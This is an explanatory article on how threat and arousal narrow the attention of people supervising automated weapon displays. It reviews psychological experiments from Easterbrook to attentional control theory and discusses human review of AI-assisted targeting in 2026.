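# Attentional narrowing under threat and the monitoring of weapon system displays

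## The operator, the display and the meaning of attentional narrowing

Attentional narrowing means using a smaller range of information than a situation offers. It is best known as an effect of threat. Frightened people tend to keep attending to whatever seems most important and to miss much of the rest. Psychologists have studied it in laboratories since the 1950s, and researchers later studied it in pilots, police officers and soldiers. Much less research deals with people who oversee automated weapons through a screen.

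A typical case is the supervisor of a ship's air-defence system during a missile attack. The system has detected an object closing at speed, labelled it hostile and started a countdown to launch. A camera feed shows a small bright shape. Beside it, a table lists the heights and speeds of this object and forty others. It shows the object climbing, which is odd for a missile near the end of its flight. A status light indicates a fault in the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft. Somebody on one of two voice channels is reporting a friendly jet on its way home. The supervisor has perhaps twenty seconds to stop the launch, and believes that the ship will be hit if the label is right. The table, the status light and the voice report all give reasons to doubt the label, but the supervisor may attend only to the label and the countdown.

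### Approving an engagement and vetoing one

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The system acts by itself, while a person oversees it and can approve, correct or stop its actions. The supervisor's job is mostly to watch the automation, judge whether it is working correctly, and step in when it is not. The supervisor does not steer the missile or tune the radar.

The importance of a supervisor noticing something depends on the kind of authority the job carries. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, distinguishes them mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected, either singly or as a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Its software may still find, track and identify candidates,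 point them out, rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Some autonomous systems are "operator-supervised", which means that an operator can terminate an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

In the first arrangement the weapon fires only if the operator approves, whereas in the operator-supervised one it fires unless the operator vetoes. If the operator freezes or looks elsewhere, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, so a missed warning does harm only if the operator then approves the engagement. With a veto, failing to notice the warning in time is enough. Approval is still a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an operator who expects a missile to arrive within seconds has a strong reason to approve, and may do so based on the same few cues that led the software to its recommendation.

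American policy also makes systems that give the operator a veto easiest to field where attacks come fastest. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The exemption is reasonable because a person approving each shot could not keep up with a salvo. But some of these supervisors are inside the base, vessel or vehicle under attack, and they have the least time to look around.

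The hardware also doesn't always determine which role an operator has. Just Security noted in July 2026 that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change of orders could therefore turn an approver into a vetoer at the same console, making the consequences of a missed warning worse without changing much on the screen.

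### What the display shows

A warship's air-defence crew usually works in a closed room below or behind the bridge and follows events outside through instruments. The main display is a map on which each symbol stands for a track, the system's record of one detected object's position, course, speed, altitude and assigned identity. The system infers tracks from sensor returns, and they can be wrong. Two radars may produce two tracks for one aircraft, or the system may attach old information to a new object. An identity assigned early can also stay on the screen after the evidence for it has changed. The map shows identity by colour and shape, but the altitude and speed that would expose the mistake often appear as numbers in a table or pop-up panel.

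Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded query, and the transponder of a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an enemy missile, a neutral aircraft and a friendly jet with a broken transponder can all fail to give one. If the ship's own IFF equipment fails, the ship gets no valid replies from any friendly aircraft, and the only sign of the fault may be a small light or a line of text. Crews also listen to several voice circuits, some inside the ship and some by radio, and a correction or an order to hold fire may come over any of them.

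A ground-based air defence crew uses much the same picture of tracks, but is smaller and works in a vehicle or shelter with a link to a higher command post. The link carries tracks from other radars and orders to cease fire. When it fails, the map can still look complete even though it draws on fewer sources.

A drone crew works mainly from video. The camera shows a small patch of ground, with a crosshair in the middle and figures for height, range and sensor status around the border. The crew also has maps, typed chat and voices to follow. The crew may fail to notice a child who walks into the corner of the frame, or the child may be just outside the frame, where no amount of attention to the screen would help. Accounts of strikes tend not to distinguish these two failures, though a wider camera view fixes only the second.

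Newer targeting software puts another layer over the video. The US military's main example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), computer-vision models find potential targets in live drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box. People are responsible for checking the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then uses one interface to pick a detected target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.

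Putting everything on one map can save analysts time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that before such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. But the design also gives one operator more and more information to watch, and the yellow box determines where the operator looks first. The box is an example of target cueing, in which automation marks a suspected target on a display.

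A Department of Defense directive requires these interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on system status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but they govern only what the display offers. A fault light can meet them even if a frightened operator never looks at it, so only testing with people under realistic pressure could show whether operators notice it. The directive does call for realistic operational testing of the weapons.

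### Cues, threat and arousal

In this field, a cue is any piece of information an operator could use, such as an object in the video, a track's altitude, a status light or a spoken warning. Researchers often say that stress makes people miss "peripheral" cues, but the word has two meanings. A cue can be peripheral in space, meaning far from where the eyes point, or in priority, meaning outside the main task, even if it is directly in front of the operator. A spoken order to cease fire has no position on the screen, but it may still be peripheral in priority for an operator absorbed in following a missile.

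In narrowing by position, called spatial tunnel vision, operators are more likely to miss a cue the farther it is from their point of gaze. Operators with priority narrowing stop attending to the less important cues, wherever those are. A designer needs to know which type is occurring, because moving the altitude figure next to the crosshair should help an operator with spatial tunnel vision but may do nothing for one who has stopped treating altitude as relevant.

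The terms for the cause of attentional narrowing are less settled than those for the narrowing itself. In *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a review for NASA, Staal (2004) remarked that there seem to be as many definitions of stress as stress researchers. Some define it by the conditions that people face, such as heat or time pressure, and others by the body's response. Staal preferred a formulation by the psychologist Joseph McGrath with three elements, all as the person perceives them: the demand, their ability to cope with it, and the importance of coping.

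Threat here means a perceived prospect of harm to oneself, to others one is responsible for, or to one's standing. An operator is therefore under threat when they mistake an airliner for an incoming missile, but not when they are unaware of a real one. The definition can also apply to a drone crew thousands of kilometres from the fighting, who cannot be hurt but may fear for troops on the ground or for their own careers.

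Arousal is bodily and mental activation. Staal cites a definition of it as a hypothetical construct that represents the level of central nervous system activity, on a scale from sleep to alertness. Experimenters cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from heart rate, pupil size or skin conductance. Arousal can occur without fear, for example when a person runs up a flight of stairs. State anxiety is the anxiety a person feels at the moment, as distinct from trait anxiety, a lasting disposition to feel anxious.

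These distinctions determine what an experiment can show. J. A. Easterbrook's influential 1959 hypothesis, that rising arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses, concerns activation in general. An experiment that raises arousal with loud noise therefore provides evidence about noise and activation, but perhaps little about a crew that expects to die. The term "attentional narrowing" describes a result without specifying its cause. A compelling display can hold an operator's attention on one element for too long even when the operator is not afraid, which human-factors researchers call attentional tunneling.

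### Long watches, overload and things in plain sight

Operators also miss warnings through loss of vigilance, which is easy to confuse with the effect of threat. People who watch a quiet display for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, found that the decline began within about half an hour. The cause is monotony, and shorter watches help. Loss of vigilance can make operators miss even the signal they are there to find. An air-defence crew may suffer from both conditions in one shift, with hours of empty sky and then a minute of alarm.

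The other is overload, when more information arrives than a person can process in the time available. Even a calm operator monitoring sixty tracks while three people talk will neglect something. It is then reasonable to neglect the least important things, which looks the same to an observer as priority narrowing. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the workload constant and change only the threat. But a massed attack brings more tracks and more fear together, so an investigator who finds that a crew missed a warning can seldom tell whether overload or fear was the cause.

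Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible because attention is elsewhere. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game.

Those viewers were in no danger, so a supervisor can overlook a plain warning even without stress. Evidence for a separate effect of threat must therefore show that threat makes such misses more frequent or changes what people miss.

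### Human review at the pace of 2026

The matter became somewhat more urgent when the United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, human officers supposedly reviewed every target, but analysts worry that the time for review keeps shrinking.

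A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This doesn't measure how long a reviewer spent on each, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets well beforehand. But staffing also suggests that each target gets less human attention. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS holds that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover output and staffing, not how often reviewers catch wrong labels.

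The worst known error of the campaign is a poor example of narrowed attention. On the first day, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to the preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. If the map didn't show the school, a calm reviewer could have studied it and found nothing wrong, because better attention only helps operators notice cues that reach them in some form.

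Critics of the review process have mostly focused on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output and overlook problems it has not flagged, rather than on attentional narrowing. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives the example of a false intelligence report, prepared by an analyst with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when somebody found the mistake. Automation bias does not require fear and can affect an analyst doing unhurried desk work. Fear might make it worse if a threatened person relies more on the most prominent cue and that cue is the machine's label.

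Governments have meanwhile kept writing human supervision into their rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A draft law that a Senate committee finished on 10 June is more detailed. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would require supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or terminating, and adequate monitoring data for the people in control. It would also keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had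 a clear definition.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. International rules look further off, as United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

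The American texts are all based on the assumption that a supervisor who has the data and the means to stop an engagement will notice when to use them. Crews that had the data and the means have still fired on their own side, as the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg did when they shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. The questions are therefore which warnings a supervisor under threat misses, how this happens, and whether better alerts or training can prevent it.

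## How arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses

Psychologists in the 1950s were trying to explain why emotion improved people's performance in some experiments and impaired it in others. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, argued that people use fewer cues the more aroused they are, and that this single process could produce both results.

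According to Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973), people at low arousal are unselective and take in cues irrelevant to the task. As arousal rises, they discard cues, starting with the irrelevant ones, and performance improves. Once only relevant cues remain, further narrowing removes cues the task requires, so performance falls. If complex tasks need more cues than simple ones, performance should start to fall at a lower level of arousal on complex tasks.

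A graph of performance against arousal would therefore look like an upside-down U. Psychologists already knew this shape as the Yerkes-Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to tell two brightnesses apart. Stronger shocks sped up learning up to a point, then slowed it, and the best shock was weaker when the brightnesses were hard to distinguish. Kahneman called this a crude experiment with a few dozen mice, but thought its conclusions held in a remarkably wide range of situations. Easterbrook suggested a reason for the shape.

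### A worked example with ten cues

In an example with invented numbers, a ship's air-defence supervisor has ten cues available during an attack. The supervisor ranks them from most to least important: the hostile label, the countdown, the object's closing speed, its shape on camera, its altitude, the light that indicates a fault in the IFF equipment, the voice report of a friendly jet, the track of a distant ferry, talk about another ship's fuel, and a maintenance message. The last three have no bearing on the attack.

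One of the supervisor's tasks is to confirm that the system is responding to the object it has labelled hostile, which requires the first three cues on the list. Another is to judge whether the label is right, which requires the first seven. In a hypothetical scoring scheme, the supervisor starts each task with 100 points, loses an equal share of the 100 for each needed cue left out, and loses 5 points for each unneeded cue attended to. As arousal rises, the supervisor stops using cues, starting from the bottom of the list.

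| Arousal | Cues still in use | Score on the three-cue task | Score on the seven-cue task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 | 65 | 85 |
| Low | 7 | 80 | 100 |
| Moderate | 5 | 90 | 71 |
| High | 3 | 100 | 43 |
| Very high | 1 | 33 | 14 |

The penalty of 5 points is arbitrary, so only the shape of each column is meaningful. Both columns rise and then fall, but at the level of arousal where the supervisor does best on the three-cue task, they have already lost more than half their points on the seven-cue task. A crew could therefore feel sharp and carry out the engagement drill well while getting worse at noticing that the target is a friendly aircraft, and an exercise that scored only the drill would record an improvement.

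The example also assumes that the supervisor has ranked the cues sensibly. If the supervisor ranks altitude last, behind the maintenance message, they stop using it at the first small rise in arousal. The score on the seven-cue task immediately drops from 85 to 71, and no level of arousal can raise it above 86. People first lose the cues they consider least important, and in a surprising situation their ranking may be quite different from the cues' real importance.

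Kahneman doubted that the hypothesis explains the rising half of the curve. It implies that drowsy people perform badly because they take in too much of what is around them, which he thought unlikely. People who have missed a night's sleep can do almost any task normally if they are motivated enough, and he attributed their lapses to failing to engage with the task or to notice their own poor results.

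The curve itself has better support. In experiments by Wilkinson that Kahneman reviews, loud noise and lack of sleep each harmed performance on a complex reaction task, but the two together did less harm than lack of sleep alone, as though the noise had woken people up. Telling people how well they were doing usually improved their performance, but in loud noise it made them do worse, presumably because they were already too aroused. These results fit an inverted U, but they don't show how many cues people were using.

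### Divers and a fake descent

Experimenters usually find out which cues people drop by giving them two tasks at once and seeing which one they do worse on. In 1952 Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin had people track a moving target while watching for occasional signals at the edge of vision. When the experimenters raised the pay for both tasks and added no other pressure, people tracked better but monitored the signals less well.

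*Underwater Work Measurement Techniques* (Weltman, Egstrom and colleagues, 1971), a report to the US Navy, describes two experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, that added danger by testing divers. The first, published in the mid-1960s, tested novice divers on the surface, in a tank and in the ocean. The divers watched for a light at the edge of their vision, sometimes as their only task and sometimes while also doing a demanding visual task. On the surface, the extra task did not affect how well they watched for the light, but during dives one identifiable group took much longer to respond to it.

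Attention narrowed in only some of the novices, although all of them dived. An average for the whole class would have hidden this difference, and members of a weapon crew might vary in the same way. But the dives could not show that fear caused the narrowing, because diving also involves physical effort and an unfamiliar environment, which affect the body whether or not the diver is afraid.

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom simulated a dive on dry land. They refitted a disused altitude chamber to look like a high-pressure facility and told 15 men that the pressure inside would rise to that of a 60-foot dive. Air hissed and the pressure gauges moved, but the pressure stayed the same. Each man worked at his own pace through a visual acuity test, locating the small gap in each of a series of circles called Landolt rings. He also had to report a light that flashed at the edge of his diving mask. Another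 15 men did the same tasks outside the chamber.

The two groups did equally well on the rings, but the men in the chamber detected significantly fewer of the lights and had significantly higher heart rates. On a questionnaire, they scored in the range for "mild" anxiety, while the men outside scored in the normal range. The Navy report does not give the detection rates or heart rates, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

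The scores on the rings were equal, whereas they should have been lower if fear had simply made the men worse at everything. The men seem to have protected the main task at the expense of the secondary one, as Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts. Mild anxiety was enough to do this, which suggests that operators can begin to miss things even when they don't fear for their lives.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The men in the chamber had hissing air and moving gauges around them, and this distraction may explain some of the missed lights. The flash was also both far from the rings and lower in priority, so the result does not establish whether distance or priority made the men miss it.

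The flash in the chamber had nothing to do with the rings, whereas an IFF fault light on a weapon console bears directly on the supervisor's main decision. A supervisor who understands this may keep monitoring the light for longer than the men in the chamber monitored the flash.

Experience may also help with some tasks. In related work by the same laboratory, novices took longer to assemble a pipe structure in the ocean than in a tank and made more mistakes on written problems. Experienced divers assembled it about as fast in both places, but in the ocean they tended to hurry the parts of the job that required judgement and did worse on the problems. A trained weapon crew might likewise carry out its drill as usual under threat but make worse judgements.

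### Better selection or a drained capacity

If arousal removes irrelevant cues first, stress should sometimes make people better at ignoring distractions. Chajut and Algom (2003), in *Selective Attention Improves Under Stress*, call this the attention view and tested it against two other theories. According to the capacity view, stress uses up a limited supply of attention. Because picking out what matters takes effort, stressed people should do it badly and take in mainly what long habit has made easy to process. Ironic process theory predicts that stress makes the very things people are trying to ignore come to mind more readily.

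The Stroop task can separate these predictions. People have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. They tend to read the word automatically, which slows their answer. On the attention view, stress should reduce this delay because the word is the less important cue. On the capacity view, the delay should grow because resisting the habit of reading takes effort that a stressed person can't spare. Chajut and Algom used the task in a series of experiments and found that selective attention improved under stress, which is consistent with the attention view.

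This could also happen if stress made people try harder to control their attention. Booth (2018), in *Reduced Stroop Interference Under Stress*, looked for signs of this extra effort in 59 students in Istanbul. Half expected very loud beeps at unpredictable moments and half expected very quiet ones. In fact, everyone heard three one-second tones, at 96 decibels in one group and 60 in the other. The students who heard the loud tones reported more stress, and conflicting words slowed them less.

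Booth then tested whether stress strengthens the suppression of ignored words. People usually respond more slowly to a colour if they have just ignored its name, partly because some of the suppression lingers. Stronger suppression should have increased this slowing, but Booth found no sign that it increased. The evidence for no change was weak by Booth's own calculation, so the result favours a loss of cues over better control but does not settle the question.

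The design also weakens an explanation Houston and Jones suggested in 1967, that people who do the Stroop task in constant noise are busy suppressing the noise, and that this helps them suppress the words. Booth's students heard only three seconds of sound in the whole task, so they had little to suppress.

Better selection helps only when the discarded cue is useless, as the word in the Stroop task always is. In the example of the ten cues, the same process would first lead the supervisor to ignore the distracting ferry and then to miss the voice report of a friendly jet. Chajut and Algom's result therefore supports Easterbrook but does not suggest that stressed operators are safer.

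Some other experiments fit the hypothesis less well. Donald Broadbent briefly showed people pairs of words, one in heavy print and one much fainter. Loud noise made them slightly better at identifying the heavy word but worse at identifying the faint one, apparently because the heavy word was harder to ignore. In another of his tests, noise made people worse at picking out digits of one colour from a mixture of red and white, but slightly better when they could report any digits they liked. Kahneman concluded that highly aroused people concentrate on whatever is dominant and become worse at selecting by fine distinctions. A supervisor at a console could therefore attend to a bright hostile symbol instead of a small altitude figure, even while knowing that the figure is more important.

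Kahneman also objected that highly aroused people seem easily distracted in everyday life, whereas the hypothesis implies that they should concentrate best. He drew on the work of the psychologist Paul Wachtel, who compared attention to a beam of light and distinguished the beam's width from its movement. Arousal might narrow the beam and make it less steady, so that a person takes in little at any moment but keeps jumping from one thing to another. Kahneman thought the evidence for narrowing was much better than the evidence for jumping.

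The second possibility has not been ruled out. Marsh, Robinson and colleagues (2026) linked acute stress to more distraction by sound. Booth notes that studies of people who report feeling anxious have found more interference in the Stroop task, the opposite of what loud noise produces. Partly for such reasons, Easterbrook's hypothesis now has competitors. Kim and Anderson (2020) list attentional control theory and other models based on limited resources.

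### Whether threat or arousal does the work

In *Threat but not arousal narrows attention*, van Steenbergen, Band and Hommel (2011) read Easterbrook as attributing narrowing to a drive or motivation to withdraw, which is closer to fear than to excitement. Psychologists usually read him as writing about arousal of any kind, which they call a misinterpretation.

Van Steenbergen and colleagues tested the difference on 11 students at Leiden University. Each trial began with an unpleasant, neutral or pleasant picture. About two seconds after the picture disappeared, a small cross appeared to the left or right. In some blocks the students had to look at the cross, and in others they had to look the opposite way, which takes longer because they must suppress the reflex to glance at anything new. The gap between the two reaction times measures how strongly the cross captures the eyes, and the researchers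 took a smaller gap to mean more selective attention.

The students' pupils widened after both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, a sign of arousal. But the difference in reaction time was about the same after pleasant pictures (76 milliseconds) as after neutral ones (75), and smaller after unpleasant ones (61). It also did not depend on how much the pupils widened on a given trial. Van Steenbergen and colleagues concluded that arousal alone is not enough to narrow attention.

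This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The pupil response to pleasant pictures was only marginally significant, so the pleasant and unpleasant pictures may not have been equally arousing. The difference between looking at the cross and looking away was smaller after unpleasant pictures mainly because the students took 11 milliseconds longer to look at the cross. The 3 milliseconds they gained in looking away could easily be chance. They may still have been thinking about the picture, as the experimenters partly concede. An unpleasant photograph is also not much of a threat, since nobody expects it to harm them. The task had only one object to look at, so it could not measure how many cues people use.

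Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, replied that arousal and threat both contribute. In their laboratory's experiments, people saw a display whose timing depended on a cue, which was meant to change their alertness without provoking emotion. The more alert people gave more weight to the targets and distinguished them better from distractors, while the number of items they could hold in visual short-term memory tended to fall. They argue that general arousal is enough to narrow attention, and that threat adds to this effect because the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in judging danger, signals that the threatening object deserves extra weight. Their argument is weakened by the assumption that the timing changed arousal, since the reply reports no bodily measure of it.

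Older experiments support their side of the dispute. In the 1952 tracking study, extra pay had the expected effect without any threat. Enoch Callaway concluded that atropine, which lowers arousal, tended to help people register peripheral cues, while amphetamine did the reverse. A 1964 experiment by McNamara and Fisch, which Sørensen and Barratt cite, found that threat tended to have a larger effect than the prospect of money. Even van Steenbergen and colleagues mention studies in which a pleasant desire to approach something narrowed attention. Threat is therefore probably not necessary for narrowing, but it may well strengthen it.

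The dispute makes little practical difference for a supervisor on a ship under attack, who is both aroused and threatened. It matters more when people are aroused but not threatened, as in a noisy, hectic exercise. The answer also affects which cues an operator is likely to keep using. If a threatening object gets extra weight, the supervisor should attend most to the symbol of the incoming missile and more easily miss evidence that the object is harmless, a pattern that general arousal alone does not predict.

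The findings are also harder to interpret because experimenters have raised arousal in different ways. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA review (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015), points out that noise, heat, electric shocks and social threat may not all work through the same psychological mechanism. Kahneman (1973) had similarly argued that researchers should attribute a change to arousal only if several different ways of raising arousal produce it, a check they had often skipped.

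Dismukes and colleagues, like McGrath, define stress in terms of whether people believe they can cope. If they do, a difficult situation may even improve their performance. Dismukes and colleagues also warn that most laboratory studies used simple tasks and did not test experts, so the results should be applied to skilled crews only with caution.

### Deciding which cues are central

Easterbrook described peripheral cues as "occasionally or partially relevant" and central ones as immediately relevant. These descriptions leave open who decides what is relevant, and when. Suppose a frightened supervisor watches the countdown and misses the altitude. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that the altitude was peripheral. If the supervisor had noticed the altitude and missed the countdown, the supporter could say that the altitude was central. This argument is circular because it uses the result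 to label the cues and then uses the labels to explain the result, so no observation could count against it.

The inverted U has a similar problem. Without an independent measure of arousal, a researcher can explain improvement by saying that people were below the best level of arousal, and decline by saying that they were above it.

To avoid circular reasoning, an experimenter has to fix the importance of each cue before the test. Weltman's chamber study does this reasonably well, because the experimenters chose the rings as the central task before anyone went in. In *Cognitive tunneling* (1983), the experimenters put the primary task at the edge of vision, so that the most important cue was no longer in the middle. High-school volunteers performed the task either alone or in front of an audience that was judging them.

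Several experiments in Kahneman's review varied the importance of the peripheral cue. Cornsweet (1969) made the cue useful by having it announce a signal in the main task, and people used it more effectively when the signal was associated with an electric shock. Bursill found that heat no longer made people miss peripheral lights once he had emphasised them in the task. Robert Hockey attributed the neglect of peripheral lights in loud noise to the low chance of detecting one, which made them seem less important. The hypothesis is testable because the experimenters could predict which cues people would keep using.

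Hockey's finding is discouraging for weapon displays because the most serious warnings are among the rarest. An operator who has seen an IFF fault light twice in a year has had little reason to give it high priority.

The circularity objection applies much more strongly to accident investigations than to experiments. An investigator already knows that the aircraft was friendly and which warning the crew overlooked, so the warning looks decisive and the crew's attention looks narrow. It would be fairer to ask comparable crews, while calm and unaware of the outcome, to rank the cues in the same scenario. If the hypothesis is right, a threatened crew should mostly miss the cues ranked near the bottom.

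## How anxiety shifts attention from goals to whatever stands out

Easterbrook's hypothesis implies that frightened crews mostly miss cues they consider unimportant. Attentional control theory, a modern competitor, gives more weight to how conspicuous a cue is. On this theory, an anxious supervisor might keep glancing at a flashing symbol they know is irrelevant and overlook a small altitude figure they know is important.

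In *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance*, Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007) based the theory on neuroscientists Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman's distinction between two systems of attention. Goal-directed attention follows a person's aims, knowledge and expectations, as when a supervisor checks a track's altitude because a missile should not be climbing. Stimulus-driven attention responds to whatever stands out, such as a flash or a sudden noise. According to the theory, anxiety strengthens the stimulus-driven system and weakens the goal-directed one.

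Eysenck and colleagues suggest that this shift might be useful because danger can come from any direction, which makes it risky for a person who feels threatened to concentrate on one place. Spreading attention widely is safer, but it leaves less for the task. Worry also draws attention away, because thoughts about failure compete with the task much as an outside distraction does.

### Accuracy and the effort behind it

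The theory concerns three mental functions. Inhibition is the ability to resist a distraction or suppress a habitual response, as when a supervisor ignores a flashing maintenance message. Shifting means moving attention between tasks, as when the supervisor goes from the map to the voice circuit and back. Updating means keeping the contents of short-term memory current, as when the supervisor remembers which of several tracks turned most recently. Eysenck and colleagues expected anxiety to harm inhibition and shifting more than updating, which depends mainly on short-term storage.

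They also distinguished effectiveness from efficiency. Effectiveness is the quality of performance, usually measured by accuracy, and efficiency is effectiveness relative to the effort spent. Suppose two supervisors each identify 19 of 20 tracks correctly. One does it easily while following both voice circuits, but the other has to concentrate so hard that they stop taking in what the voices say. They are equally effective, but the second is less efficient. The theory predicts that anxiety harms efficiency first, because anxious people can often make up for poor control by trying harder.

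Experimenters have tested for this hidden effect by having people respond quickly to an occasional tone or light while doing a main task. A slow response suggests that the main task takes up most of their capacity. In one such task, people moved letters along the alphabet, so that "BH" plus four became "FL". Anxious people solved one- and two-letter problems as well as others did, but they responded more slowly to the extra signal during two-letter problems. In other experiments with up to four letters, their answers also got worse as the problems became harder. An anxious operator might likewise seem competent in a light engagement but fail in a heavier one.

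Anxious people may have responded slowly to the extra signal because they had run out of capacity or because, as Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts, they neglected the secondary task. Eysenck and Payne found that when anxious people thought they were being judged, their responses slowed in proportion to the number of letters, which fits a shortage of capacity somewhat better.

### One trial of the antisaccade task

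Researchers usually test inhibition with the antisaccade task, the looking-away test that van Steenbergen and colleagues gave students after showing them pictures. A saccade is a quick eye movement. In *Inhibitory attentional control in anxiety*, Basanovic, Notebaert and colleagues (2018) used faces in the test and added a memory task.

A block of trials begins with the instruction "AWAY". On each trial, the person looks at a cross in the middle of the screen and then has two seconds to memorise a row of six digits. After another cross, a face appears on the left or right for 600 milliseconds. The person has to resist glancing at it and look at the empty side of the screen. A single digit then appears, and the person indicates whether it was in the row. In other blocks the instruction is "TOWARDS", and the person looks at the face. An eye tracker records how long the eyes take to start moving.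 The antisaccade cost is the average time for looking away minus the average time for looking towards. A larger cost suggests weaker inhibition.

Basanovic and colleagues analysed results from 23 students with high trait anxiety and 20 with low trait anxiety. The average delay was 105 milliseconds for the anxious students and 76 for the others. Students looked the wrong way on about 15 percent of the "AWAY" trials, with no reliable difference between the groups, so the anxious students were about as accurate but less efficient. The two experiments in *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* had produced the same pattern, with a larger effect for threatening cues. Basanovic and colleagues found no such difference between angry, happy and neutral faces.

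Weaker inhibition may not explain the whole gap between the groups. On average, the anxious students took about 18 milliseconds longer to look away from a face but were about 10 milliseconds quicker to look towards one, so roughly a third of the gap came from faster reflexes. A stronger stimulus-driven system would produce both differences, although either could be due to chance in groups this small.

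Delays of this size would hardly matter at a weapon console. If each of fifty glances took 28 milliseconds longer, the supervisor would lose only 1.4 seconds. The more serious risk is that the effort of staying accurate leaves the supervisor too little mental capacity to process an unexpected voice report.

### The combined evidence on anxious people

A 2019 meta-analysis by Shi, Sharpe and Abbott combined 58 studies with 8,292 participants. Anxious people's attentional control averaged 0.58 standard deviations below that of less anxious people (Hedges' g = −0.58). If scores follow a bell curve, the average anxious person had poorer control than about 72 percent of the less anxious group. Consistent with the theory, anxiety reduced efficiency but not effectiveness, and it impaired inhibition and switching but not updating. The deficits were larger in studies that made heavy mental demands,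 which also fits the theory.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the meta-analysis covered people's ratings of their own attention as well as their performance on tasks. According to *Assessing anxiety-linked impairment in attentional control without eye-tracking*, much of this literature relies on questionnaires. Anxious people may judge their concentration more harshly. A University of Sydney thesis, *A New Cognitive Paradigm For Measuring Attentional Control and Attentional Bias in Children and Adults*, measured the performance of 115 adults trial by trial. It found no loss of control in the more anxious adults, who did better when the distractors were threatening.

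Researchers also disagree about the role of inhibition. *Subclinical anxiety and depression are associated with deficits in attentional target facilitation* attributes the problem to a weaker attentional boost for what a person is looking for, rather than to poorer suppression of distractors. If so, removing clutter from a display might help an anxious operator less than making the important figure easier to find.

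The evidence for stronger stimulus-driven attention is thinner, and much of it concerns threatening faces or words. Minnick, Pérez-Edgar and Soto (2020), in *A Disruption in the Balance of Attentional Systems Plays a Role in Trait Anxiety*, used neutral material. They briefly showed 59 students an array of coloured squares, then showed it again, sometimes with one colour changed. The more anxious students decided faster whether anything had changed and were no less accurate. Anxiety can therefore help with a task that mainly requires noticing things.

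Few of these studies tested people who resemble a weapon crew. One exception is *Behavior characteristics of the attention network of military personnel with high and low trait anxiety*, which found no significant difference between the high- and low-anxiety groups in alertness, orienting or inhibition. The high-anxiety group's inhibition score was about 14 milliseconds worse, but scores varied so much within each group that the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

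### Anxious people and threatened people

Most of the evidence for attentional control theory compares people who score high and low on a trait-anxiety questionnaire, often while they sit in a quiet room. This shows how an anxious disposition relates to attention, but not necessarily what happens when a calm person comes under threat. Anxious people may also differ from others in ways the questionnaire does not measure.

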